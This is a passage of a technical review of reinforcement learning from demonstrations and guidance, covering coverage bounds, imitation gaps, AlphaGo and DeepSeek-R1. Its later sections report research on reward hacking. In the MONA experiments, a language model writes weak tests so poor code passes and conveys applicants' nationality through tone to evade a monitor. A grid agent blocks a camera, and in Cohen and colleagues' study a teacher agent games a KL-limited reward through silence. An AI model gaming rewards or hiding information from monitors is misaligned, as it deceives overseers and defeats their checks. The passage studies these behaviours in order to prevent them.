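$$\frac{d_h^{*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

over all steps, states and actions. Uchendu and colleagues rated their guide policies with a similar ratio, but for states only. A demonstrator who always opens the combination lock has a $C$ of 1. A policy that is right 90% of the time at each step has a $C$ of 8.2, and a random one about a million. If the data lack even one of the right actions, $C$ is infinite.

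Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, worked out how much a good $\mu$ can save. A learner could run $\mu$ to collect data and compute a policy from them, giving low values to actions with little data. Or it could ignore $\mu$ and explore systematically from scratch. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, these two strategies need

$$\frac{H^3 S C}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

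attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall from the best return. The data therefore help only if $C$ is smaller than $A$. Xie and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no mixture of the two strategies beats the better one. Their hard example has many separate choices, and $\mu$ picks at random among a few candidate actions that include the best. The learner knows which candidates to try, but still has to try them all.

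By this standard, a 90% policy does not help in the lock, because 8.2 is more than the two available actions. This agrees with the earlier result that an agent that never repeats a mistake needs at most 21 attempts. But the bounds grow with the number of states, so they are not very informative about learning from pixels.

Combining the strategies does pay if $\mu$ is good for only part of the task. Suppose it covers the best policy up to step $h$ and may be useless afterwards. The learner can follow $\mu$ to step $h$, explore systematically from there, and then learn the early steps from $\mu$'s data. This takes about

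$$\frac{H^2 h S C + (H-h)^3 S A C^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts. With 20 steps, ten actions and a $C$ of 2 over the first 18 steps, the formula gives less than a fifth of the figure for exploring from scratch. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* also argues that combining recorded data with new experience can provably reduce the number of samples needed in problems of this kind.

### What changes with function approximation

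In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied learners that estimate Q-values with a general function instead of a table. Their method, Hy-Q, needs no exploration bonus. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, adds the result to its data and refits the function to recorded and new steps together.

To see why this can work, let $\hat V$ be the agent's estimate of its return from the start, $V^{\pi}$ the return it actually gets, and $V^{e}$ the return of a good policy that the data cover. Then

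$$V^{e} - V^{\pi} = (V^{e} - \hat V) + (\hat V - V^{\pi}).$$

1. The first bracket can be large only if the estimates are too low along the good policy's path. The recorded data cover that path, so refitting keeps those errors small.
2. The second can be large only if the estimates are inaccurate along the agent's own path. The agent then follows that path, and the next refit uses what it found there.
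3. So either both brackets are small and the agent is nearly as good as the covered policy, or it has gained new information. If the estimates can be wrong in only a limited number of independent ways, this process soon ends.

Recorded data alone can't replace the second step. Song and colleagues give an example with two rooms. In the first room, both actions earn 1. In the second, only one action does, and the data never show which. The best returns from the two rooms are equal, so a learner limited to the recorded data may choose the second room and then the wrong action. An agent that can act can enter the second room and try both actions to learn which one earns 1.

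The proof replaces the ratio of visits with a ratio of errors, which compares how wrong the estimates can be on the good policy's path with how wrong they are on the data. This ratio can be finite even if the data lacks some states, provided that the estimates generalise to them. But several of the proof's premises are doubtful for deep networks. The network must be able to represent exactly the result of a Q-learning update to any function it can represent. A larger network doesn't guarantee this, because it also adds functions that need updating. Each refit must find the best fit, which gradient descent may not do. And nobody knows whether the errors in a game played from pixels vary in as few independent ways as the proof requires.

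Hy-Q still worked in the experiments. One used a lock with 100 steps, ten actions and noisy, high-dimensional observations. In the harder of two datasets, the states came from perfect play but the actions were random, so the coverage ratio was only 10 even though the actions were not useful to copy. Behaviour cloning and a standard offline method failed, while Hy-Q opened the lock with a fifth to a tenth of the data that the best method without recordings needed.

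In Montezuma's Revenge, Song and colleagues mixed recordings from a trained agent that scored about 6,400 with recordings of random play. DQfD did well with the agent's data alone, did worse when a fifth of the data was random, and failed when half was. Hy-Q still learned well from the half-random data, and needed less than a tenth as much play as an agent using only an exploration bonus. Mixing in an equal amount of random play can at most double the coverage ratio with respect to the trained agent, but it does much more harm to a method like DQfD, whose margin loss favours every recorded action, good or bad.

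Song and colleagues recommend using the recorded data throughout training so that the learner doesn't forget it. Zhou and colleagues' robot kept learning without the recorded data after a warm-up, so this isn't always necessary.

### Human routes and computed routes

*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) compared human demonstrations with computed ones. A simulated robot had to find an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar house within 500 steps, and was rewarded only for success. Crowdworkers spent about 2,378 hours steering the robot through 77,000 searches. For the computed demonstrations, one program produced shortest paths from a map of the house, and another explored each house systematically until it saw the object.

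Clones trained on human data performed much better, which could alone explain better results after reinforcement learning. The experimenters therefore also selected clones with similar success rates, about 48% in a sample of training houses, and trained each further by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in new houses.

| Demonstrations | Clone from about 12 million steps | Matched clone after reinforcement learning |
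|---|---|---|
| Human | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| Systematic exploration | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| Shortest paths | 6.4 | 43.6 |

In new houses, the matched policy cloned from human demonstrations was initially slightly worse than the one cloned from the systematic explorer, but what it had learned was apparently a better basis for reinforcement learning. Shortest paths don't show how to search, which a robot without a map has to do. After reinforcement learning, the policy that started from them did well in the training houses but poorly elsewhere.

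More human demonstrations gave better final policies, but reinforcement learning then improved success by less. With 20,000 demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised success by about 10 points, from 52%. With 77,000, it added 6.3 points and reached 70.4%. An agent trained with 35,000 demonstrations reached 66.4%, so the last four points took roughly 1,300 hours of human work.

A ceiling effect may explain part of the shrinking gain. Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute about 36% of the best agent's failures to faults in the simulated houses, such as missing object labels. If no policy could avoid those failures, the highest possible success rate was about 89%, and reinforcement learning removed roughly a quarter of the avoidable failures with either amount of data.

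The gains also depended on how training began. The human data contained only successes, so a critic trained on it would have produced value estimates that were too high. The experimenters therefore trained the critic first on attempts by the frozen clone, then gradually let the policy change. With 20,000 demonstrations, this procedure added 9.9 points, compared with 1.6 when the critic and policy trained together from the start.

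### Learning from a mediocre demonstrator

For a learner with access to the task reward, a demonstrator only has to be better than the learner currently is. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, state this as a condition on advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \ge \beta > 0 \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

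where $\pi_b$ is the demonstrator and $\pi_k$ the learner after $k$ updates. If a mediocre demonstrator is right 70% of the time in the lock, it satisfies this condition while the learner guesses, but not once the learner is right 80% of the time.

POfD, which Bingyi Kang and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns resemblance to the demonstrator into a reward. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's, and the agent trains on

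$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda\, r_D(s,a),$$

where $r_D$ is higher the more the behaviour looks like the demonstrator's. Before the first success, this extra reward leads the agent to where the demonstrator went. The agent can then surpass the demonstrator if the task reward for a better method outweighs the lost resemblance.

Whether demonstrations help depends on $\lambda$, the weight on the bonus for resembling the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator's slow route has a task return of 0.6 and a weighted bonus of 0.5, while a faster route has 0.9 and 0.1. The slow route has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. If $\lambda$ is halved, the faster route has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.85.

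Rengarajan and colleagues' method, LOGO, lets the demonstrator's influence fade. Each update has two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the task reward, moving at most a KL divergence of $\delta$ from the current policy.
2. From there, move as close to the demonstrator as possible, within a second limit $\delta_k$.

Before the agent finds any reward, the first step has no signal to learn from, so only the second step improves the policy. As learning progresses, the algorithm shrinks $\delta_k$ until only ordinary reinforcement learning remains. The Q-filter, by contrast, estimates in each state whether the demonstrator's action is still better than the agent's.

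Rengarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in return from each update. While the advantage condition holds, the demonstrator adds $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ to this bound, minus a penalty for the remaining distance from the demonstrator. Once the condition fails, the second step can reduce the return only by an amount proportional to $\delta_k$. The early guarantee is weak when rewards are sparse, because $\beta$ can be no larger than the demonstrator's smallest advantage in any state. For a guessing learner and a 70% demonstrator, the advantage is 0.2 in the lock's last state but less than half a millionth in the first.

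LOGO did better in practice than this suggests. Rengarajan and colleagues made rewards sparse in four simulated control tasks and used partly trained agents as demonstrators. LOGO came close to an agent trained with dense rewards, while the same algorithm without demonstrations barely improved. Imitation alone at best matched the demonstrator. LOGO also beat DAPG in three of the four tasks. POfD learned from the demonstrations but fell short of the best policy, and Rengarajan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's lasting influence. This comparison comes from LOGO's own developers.

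Other synthetic demonstrators have also provided a useful starting point, though copying them was not enough. Khan and colleagues cloned a pretrained model that landed safely in 18 of 20 simulated Moon landings, and the policy that started from this clone landed safely in all 20. The final policy beat its demonstrator in five of their seven tasks.

However, a very poor demonstrator may not improve an agent's performance. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, gave agents a bonus for reaching states similar to those in a demonstration that recorded only every fifth state and no actions. The agents surpassed their imperfect demonstrators in every task. But in a running task with dense rewards and a deliberately bad demonstrator, they did no better than agents trained on the task reward alone, although their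 results varied less.

### Flawed demonstrations from a language model

Kadkol and Wong examined which flaws a learner picks up in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a rule-based program for a grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box. The agent earns a reward only when it finishes. The program supplied the demonstrations and chose some of the learner's exploratory actions. They then replaced one or two of the program's skills with random actions.

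They compared two ways of preparing a Q-learning agent. The direct method trains it on the program's successful attempts, much as DQfD does but without the margin loss. The value method clones the program, lets the clone act, and trains a network $V$ to predict the return from each observation. It then sets

$$Q(o,a) = V(o) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

so the agent starts with an idea of which situations are promising but no preference among actions. In a table, this would be equivalent to shaping with $V$ as the potential.

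With the direct method, the agent at first reproduced the program's actions, including wrong ones, then collapsed to almost no reward between 500,000 and one million steps. When one skill was flawed, it had recovered to a return of only 0.4 to 0.7 after two million steps. With the value method, the agent reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps for most single flaws, and its return did not collapse. An agent without demonstrations stayed near zero. The lack of a preference among actions may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because the value method also learns from failures and from complete returns.

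Random actions when picking up the key or opening the door hardly mattered, because the program soon chose the right action by accident. Random movement in search of the box cut the program's return to about 0.2 and slowed learning most, but the agent still eventually surpassed the program. With random movement towards both the door and the box, the agent's return levelled off at about 0.6.

In a separate test of the direct method, Kadkol and Wong themselves wrote three programs of different quality. On two easy tasks, the differences between the agents soon disappeared. On the key-and-box task, the agent with the worst program, which couldn't put the steps in the right order, got stuck at about 0.1.

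Coverage helps explain these results. When random actions replace a skill, the demonstrations still sometimes include the right action, so the coverage ratio stays finite. If a demonstrator always makes the same mistake, the demonstrations may never include the right action.

### When the demonstrator sees more

In one of LOGO's robot tests, the demonstrator couldn't see obstacles and nearly always hit them, but the learner had a laser scanner and learned to avoid them. A different problem arises when the demonstrator sees more than the learner, which *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the imitation gap.

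An agent starts at square 0 of a corridor numbered from −10 to 10. The goal is at one end, and the agent can see only one square ahead. The demonstrator knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, so half the recordings go left from the start and half go right. A clone trained on these recordings can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns to go each way half the time. On average, it takes 81 steps to see either end and a total of 91 to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if necessary takes 19 on average. If the action were a speed, with −1 for left and +1 for right, a clone trained to minimise squared error would output 0 and never move.

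In general, if the learner observes only $o = f(s)$, the ideal clone is

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, f(s) = o\big],$$

the average of the demonstrator's behaviour over all the states that look the same to the learner. More recordings don't help, because this is the limit that cloning approaches with unlimited data.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes repair the clone, but in a task called Poisoned Doors the clone is a worse starting point than having no clone. One door has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. Of three unlocked doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2, and their positions change every time. A demonstrator who knows the positions always opens the good unlocked door. The clone doesn't know them, so it picks one of the three at random, for an average return of −0.67, and never practises the lock.

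Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, decides state by state how much to imitate. An auxiliary policy trains only by imitation, from the learner's observations. The weight on imitation is

$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\text{demo}}(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(o)]},$$

and the remaining $1-w$ goes to reinforcement learning. Take $\alpha = 5$ and a demonstrator who is certain to go right. If the auxiliary policy gives that action a probability of 95%, the weight is 0.77. If it can manage only 50%, as in the middle of the corridor, the weight is 0.03.

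The table compares ADVISOR with other methods. The first three rows give rewards and the last two success rates in percent.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Both, without ADVISOR | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Crossing lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Crossing lava, random advice near the goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Reaching a given point in a house | 79.0 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 88.2 |
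| Finding an object in a house | 31.6 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 29.9 |

In the object search, plain reinforcement learning ended slightly ahead of ADVISOR, although ADVISOR's success rate was twice as high after a tenth of the training. Like DAgger, ADVISOR's main form also needs a demonstrator that can label any state the learner reaches. Weihs and colleagues report that a version using only recorded demonstrations did well on some of the grid tasks.

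Ramrakhya and colleagues also use the imitation gap to explain the 6.4% success rate of clones trained on shortest paths. Demonstrators who know less can therefore be better teachers. The study's crowdworkers, for example, saw the house only through the robot's camera, so their recordings showed how to search for an object whose location is unknown.

### Conditions for useful demonstrations

| Condition | Evidence | Source of the demonstrations |
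|---|---|---|
| The data include the right actions, and the learner judges recorded actions by their results | Proofs by Xie and colleagues and by Song and colleagues; Hy-Q's experiments | Synthetic: trained and random agents |
| The demonstrator is better than the learner at first, and its influence can fade | LOGO and POfD | Synthetic: partly trained agents |
| The learner can discard the demonstrator's flawed actions | Kadkol and Wong | Synthetic: a program with flaws added on purpose |
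| The demonstrator chooses actions from information the learner also has | Weihs and colleagues | Synthetic: programs with extra information |
| The demonstrations show how to search, not just the shortest route | PIRLNav | Human, compared with two programs |
| Extra demonstrations are worth their cost, which becomes less likely as their number grows | PIRLNav | Human |

The human evidence here comes from one navigation task. The results on demonstration quality are the least certain to apply to people, because partly trained agents and agents with randomly disabled skills don't make the mistakes people make. For example, human operators often hesitate in the same way each time they take over a robot.

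## How guidance can bias the learned policy

Guidance that speeds up learning can still leave an agent with a worse policy than it might have found alone. This can happen in three ways:

- The guidance changes the optimum, so a different policy is best under the objective the agent trains on. The simulated bicycle that rode in loops had this problem.
- The guidance narrows the search. The best policy stays the best, but the agent hardly ever tries the actions that lead to it.
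- The agent becomes dependent and succeeds only while the guidance lasts.

These problems need different remedies. Longer training may fix a narrowed search, but it worsens the effect of a changed optimum because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong objective. Dependence on guidance shows up only when the agent is tested without it. An agent that always starts halfway through the combination lock can learn the last ten steps perfectly and still have to guess the first ten. Qu and colleagues saw a similar gap when they told a model not to restate the human prefix. The model solved more problems with a prefix but fewer without one.

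Whether guidance can change the optimal policy depends on the training objective. Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy, and neither does starting from a behavior-cloned policy, which adds nothing to the objective. A KL penalty can change it because, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, any positive weight on the penalty anchors the policy to the base model.

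### A lock with two branches

Suppose the first action in the lock chooses between a left and a right branch, each with 19 more steps. Opening the left branch pays 1 and opening the right one pays 2, but every demonstration goes left. A clone of the demonstrator goes left 95% of the time and then makes no mistakes. It goes right 5% of the time and acts at random there, because it has no examples to copy. Its chance of opening the right branch is

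$$0.05 \times 2^{-19} \approx \frac{1}{10.5 \text{ million}}.$$

An agent that acts at random throughout goes right half the time, so it opens that branch about once in 1.05 million attempts, ten times as often as the clone.

At first, reinforcement learning makes the clone even less likely to find the better branch. Going left earns a reward of 1, while going right earns less than four millionths on average, so training lowers the probability of going right. If that probability falls to 0.1%, the agent opens the right branch about once in 524 million attempts. Going left remains the better choice until the agent can open the right branch more than half the time, which takes about 96% accuracy at every step.

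So far the optimum is unchanged, but a KL penalty towards the clone could move it. The best policy under the penalised objective opens the right branch 98% of the time with a penalty strength $\alpha$ of 0.05, but only 0.2% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$, however long training lasts.

### Does fading the guidance remove the bias?

Many methods withdraw their guidance during training. The argument that this leaves no lasting bias has five steps:

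1. After some point, the guidance no longer affects the agent's rewards, updates or actions.
2. From then on, the task reward alone determines which behaviour training favours.
3. The agent still tries every action in every situation often enough to learn its value.
4. Training continues long enough for new experience to outweigh the old.
5. The algorithm can reach the best policy from wherever the guidance left it.

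The final policy should then be as good as one trained without guidance. This holds in the limit for Q-learning with a table of values. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the starting values do not affect the final ones.

Training time is limited in practice, and a robot that made one attempt every ten seconds would need more than three years for 10.5 million attempts at the two-branch lock. Exploration also tends to shrink as a policy improves, and maintaining it lowers performance. An agent that took 10% of its actions at random would still enter the right branch 5% of the time, but it would open the left branch in only about 36% of attempts.

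The two-branch lock also has a local optimum. From the clone's policy, going right slightly more often lowers the return, and playing the right branch slightly better adds almost nothing. The large gain requires many such changes together, so a method that improves the policy in small steps is unlikely to reach it. Guidance can also end too early, as the fading bonus did in Forbes and colleagues' experiments with Montezuma's Revenge.

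Fading out the guidance therefore restores the original optimum, but if the guidance has narrowed the agent's search, fading gives the agent only a chance to recover. Most of the policies that Khan and colleagues trained outperformed their guide, so a guided start doesn't necessarily limit an agent to the guide's level. But their comparisons couldn't show whether there was a better policy that none of the agents found.

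### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The cleanest test would be to train the same agent with and without guidance, giving both plenty of time. DeepMind's Go programs come fairly close to this. AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by reinforcement learning, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to its not being constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

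The 100–0 score is weak evidence for that explanation, because the programs differed in many other ways. AlphaGo Zero used a newer type of network and combined the policy and value estimates in one network instead of two. Silver and his co-authors measured these two changes separately and found that each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. In their final tournament, a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days was 1,446 points ahead of the version that beat Lee, and network design may explain much of that gap.

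A better comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Master also used hand-designed input features and fast simulated games to judge positions, and the two programs may have had different amounts of training, so the human games were not the only difference. The result shows that a program can reach this level at Go without starting from human games, but not how much starting from them held Master back.

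Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Because the imitator never learned from winning and losing, this result shows the limits of cloning but is little evidence about whether a human start leaves a lasting bias. The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned suggests that it searched differently from people. It learned "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners meet these long capturing sequences early. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences and then came to prefer previously unknown variants.

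The rules of Go provided much of what human guidance has to provide in other tasks. They gave AlphaGo Zero an exact simulator, so it could run 1,600 simulations before each move and train its network to match the stronger moves that this search found. The rules also determined who won, and because the program played against itself, one side won every game, even when both played at random. Although the reward was delayed, the program always had successes to learn from, unlike in the lock example.

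*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports Gary Marcus's objection that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate and benefited from human knowledge in its design. Silver and colleagues, who developed AlphaGo Zero, list the rules, the grid layout of the board and its symmetries as built-in knowledge. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a program that learned by playing itself, without human games or search during training, and reached about AlphaGo's level after five months on seven graphics processors.

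### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that human-written solutions would limit a language model's exploration, partly because they often leave out reflection and checking. They therefore trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained model and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. Its success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

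However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training for the R1 model therefore began with fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, then more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first fine-tuning | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
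|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The final R1 still scored nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO and four below on GPQA, which is consistent with a narrowed search. But it caught up on AIME and scored 16 points higher in programming, so the different start did not limit performance in general.

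The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of human demonstrations, because R1's starting examples were correct solutions by R1-Zero that human annotators and another language model had rewritten in a more natural style. R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance, and its later training included general tasks. Human text influenced R1-Zero too, since both models started from a base model that had learned to imitate web pages and books. These contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the pages included answers from OpenAI's models.

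The pull towards that imitator was weak and temporary. R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and every 400 steps the experimenters replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed but not how far it could move from its starting point.

Checkable answers made this freedom practical. Guo and colleagues compared final answers with a reference, tested programs, and left out mathematical proofs because they couldn't reliably check them. They used no learned reward models for reasoning, since models tend to exploit them during large-scale training. Training R1 required learned rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use led the model to exploit them. For tasks without a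 reliable check, they used human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### When the task reward is wrong

Suppose the right branch of the lock gives a reward of 2 only because of a faulty sensor, and the designers want the left door open. An agent then does what they want only if it doesn't explore thoroughly enough to discover the right branch. Here the guidance is meant to bias the agent towards human behaviour or judgement, so fading it out would be a mistake.

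Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea. Their target is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have stopped. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the preparatory step because the later reward flows back to it. It favours the action with the highest

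$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term with an overseer's approval:

$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful in advance. TAMER also combined a short-sighted learner with human foresight, but Knox and Stone did this to stop the agent from repeating loops that earn praise, whereas Farquhar et al. want to prevent plans that people don't understand.

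In the two-branch lock, an overseer who knows only the left branch would value going left at 1 and going right at almost nothing. An agent trained with MONA would therefore always go left. This protects the designers if the reward of 2 on the right branch is a sensor error, but if that reward is real, the agent gets only half of what it could have earned.

### MONA's experiments

Two of the three experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward could influence the first step.

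In the programming experiment, the model first wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

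In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The experimenters made the correct decision match nationality every time, but match the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing, but accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters swapped the nationalities. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and swapping made no difference.

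Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to conceal. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a camera that ended the episode when it detected a box falling into a hole. An agent that considered many future steps blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. MONA prevented this. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task. Even with very noisy approval, however, the agent could finish without blocking the camera at some intermediate horizon.

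The overseer has to judge the plan, not its result. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a frozen copy of the model actually decided the loan, the hidden nationality signal returned. They expect that using a prediction market for the forecast could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the signal would predict a high reward.

### What MONA costs

With perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects what an expert would go on to achieve, MONA does at least as well as that expert. But ordinary reinforcement learning can go further, because it can discover plans whose value nobody sees in advance. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, because it looked like a blunder to top players.

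MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The agent also has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer, so designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either, since a model may have learned to pursue hacks elsewhere.

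Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because developers could usually find and patch those systems' hacks. They developed it for future systems that people may no longer be able to check. Their experiments support the mechanism, but they designed all three tasks to contain the kind of hack MONA is meant to prevent, and the language-model tasks had only two steps.

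### Why a penalty towards an imitator can fail

A KL penalty towards human behaviour is meant to keep the learned policy close to what people would do. In practice, it usually measures divergence from a model that imitates people, because nobody can compute the probabilities of people's own actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a penalty based on such a model can fail to keep the policy close to human behaviour.

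Suppose people never take a certain action in some situation, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitator still matches people very closely, since the KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01. A learner that always takes the action has an infinite divergence from the people, but its divergence from the imitator is only 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

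Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and any event $E$ that has never happened. There is a second hypothesis on which people behave the same way until $E$ happens and then pursue the reward by any means. No existing data can tell the two apart, so the imitator must give the second one some weight. If its program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it gets at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, where

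$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi).$$

Here $d$ is a constant, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes its argument, which can be the reward function $U$, the event $E$, or a number $v\xi$ that combines the target return with the imitator's probability of the history so far. When $E$ happens, the learner can switch to near-maximal reward-seeking, which adds about $\Delta$ bits to its KL divergence from the imitator. If $\Delta$ is 20, the reward-seeking hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the weight, and the switch adds about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This increase happens only once, however long the learner keeps seeking reward.

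More human data helps surprisingly little. It only makes simple events without precedent rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, relative to the unmodified model, for the whole 256-token conversation.

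With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for many such replies. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the unmodified model assigned high probability to further silence, so each additional one used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 chose the unmodified teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 85%.

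A divergence budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but it allows behaviour that the imitator would produce once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore the student in even that small a share of real teaching conversations. With the same total budget, silence was at least as common in longer conversations. They therefore recommend limiting the total divergence instead of the average per token.

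The experiment shows that a learner can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with little penalty, but it doesn't test the theory's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. The evidence comes from six agents, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had not learned well enough. The behaviour was rude at worst. Mixtral is also far from the ideal imitator in the theorem.

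### Replies and alternatives

Cohen's objection holds even if the penalty does more than slow the learner down. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a result by Korbak and colleagues that training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A strong penalty makes the update small, so the learner should stay close to behaviour that was already plausible under the pretrained model. But the prior includes any behaviour the imitator couldn't rule out, and a large enough reward for that behaviour will select it.

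Another response is to stop training early, once the policy has moved a certain distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with early stopping. With both approaches, the designer still has to choose the distance. Farquhar and colleagues object that KL divergence measures neither how dangerous an action is nor how hard it is to supervise. If overseers can't detect a hack, they also can't tell whether the limit is strict enough.

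Replacing KL with another measure could make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. A learner limited by this distance raises the probability only of actions that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitator is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out any action that the imitator never takes.

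They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 30%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, a learner within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the human.

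Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model. It would need people available to answer its requests, although the theory predicts fewer requests over time. Like MONA, it would also lose some of the performance that comes from acting in ways no person would.
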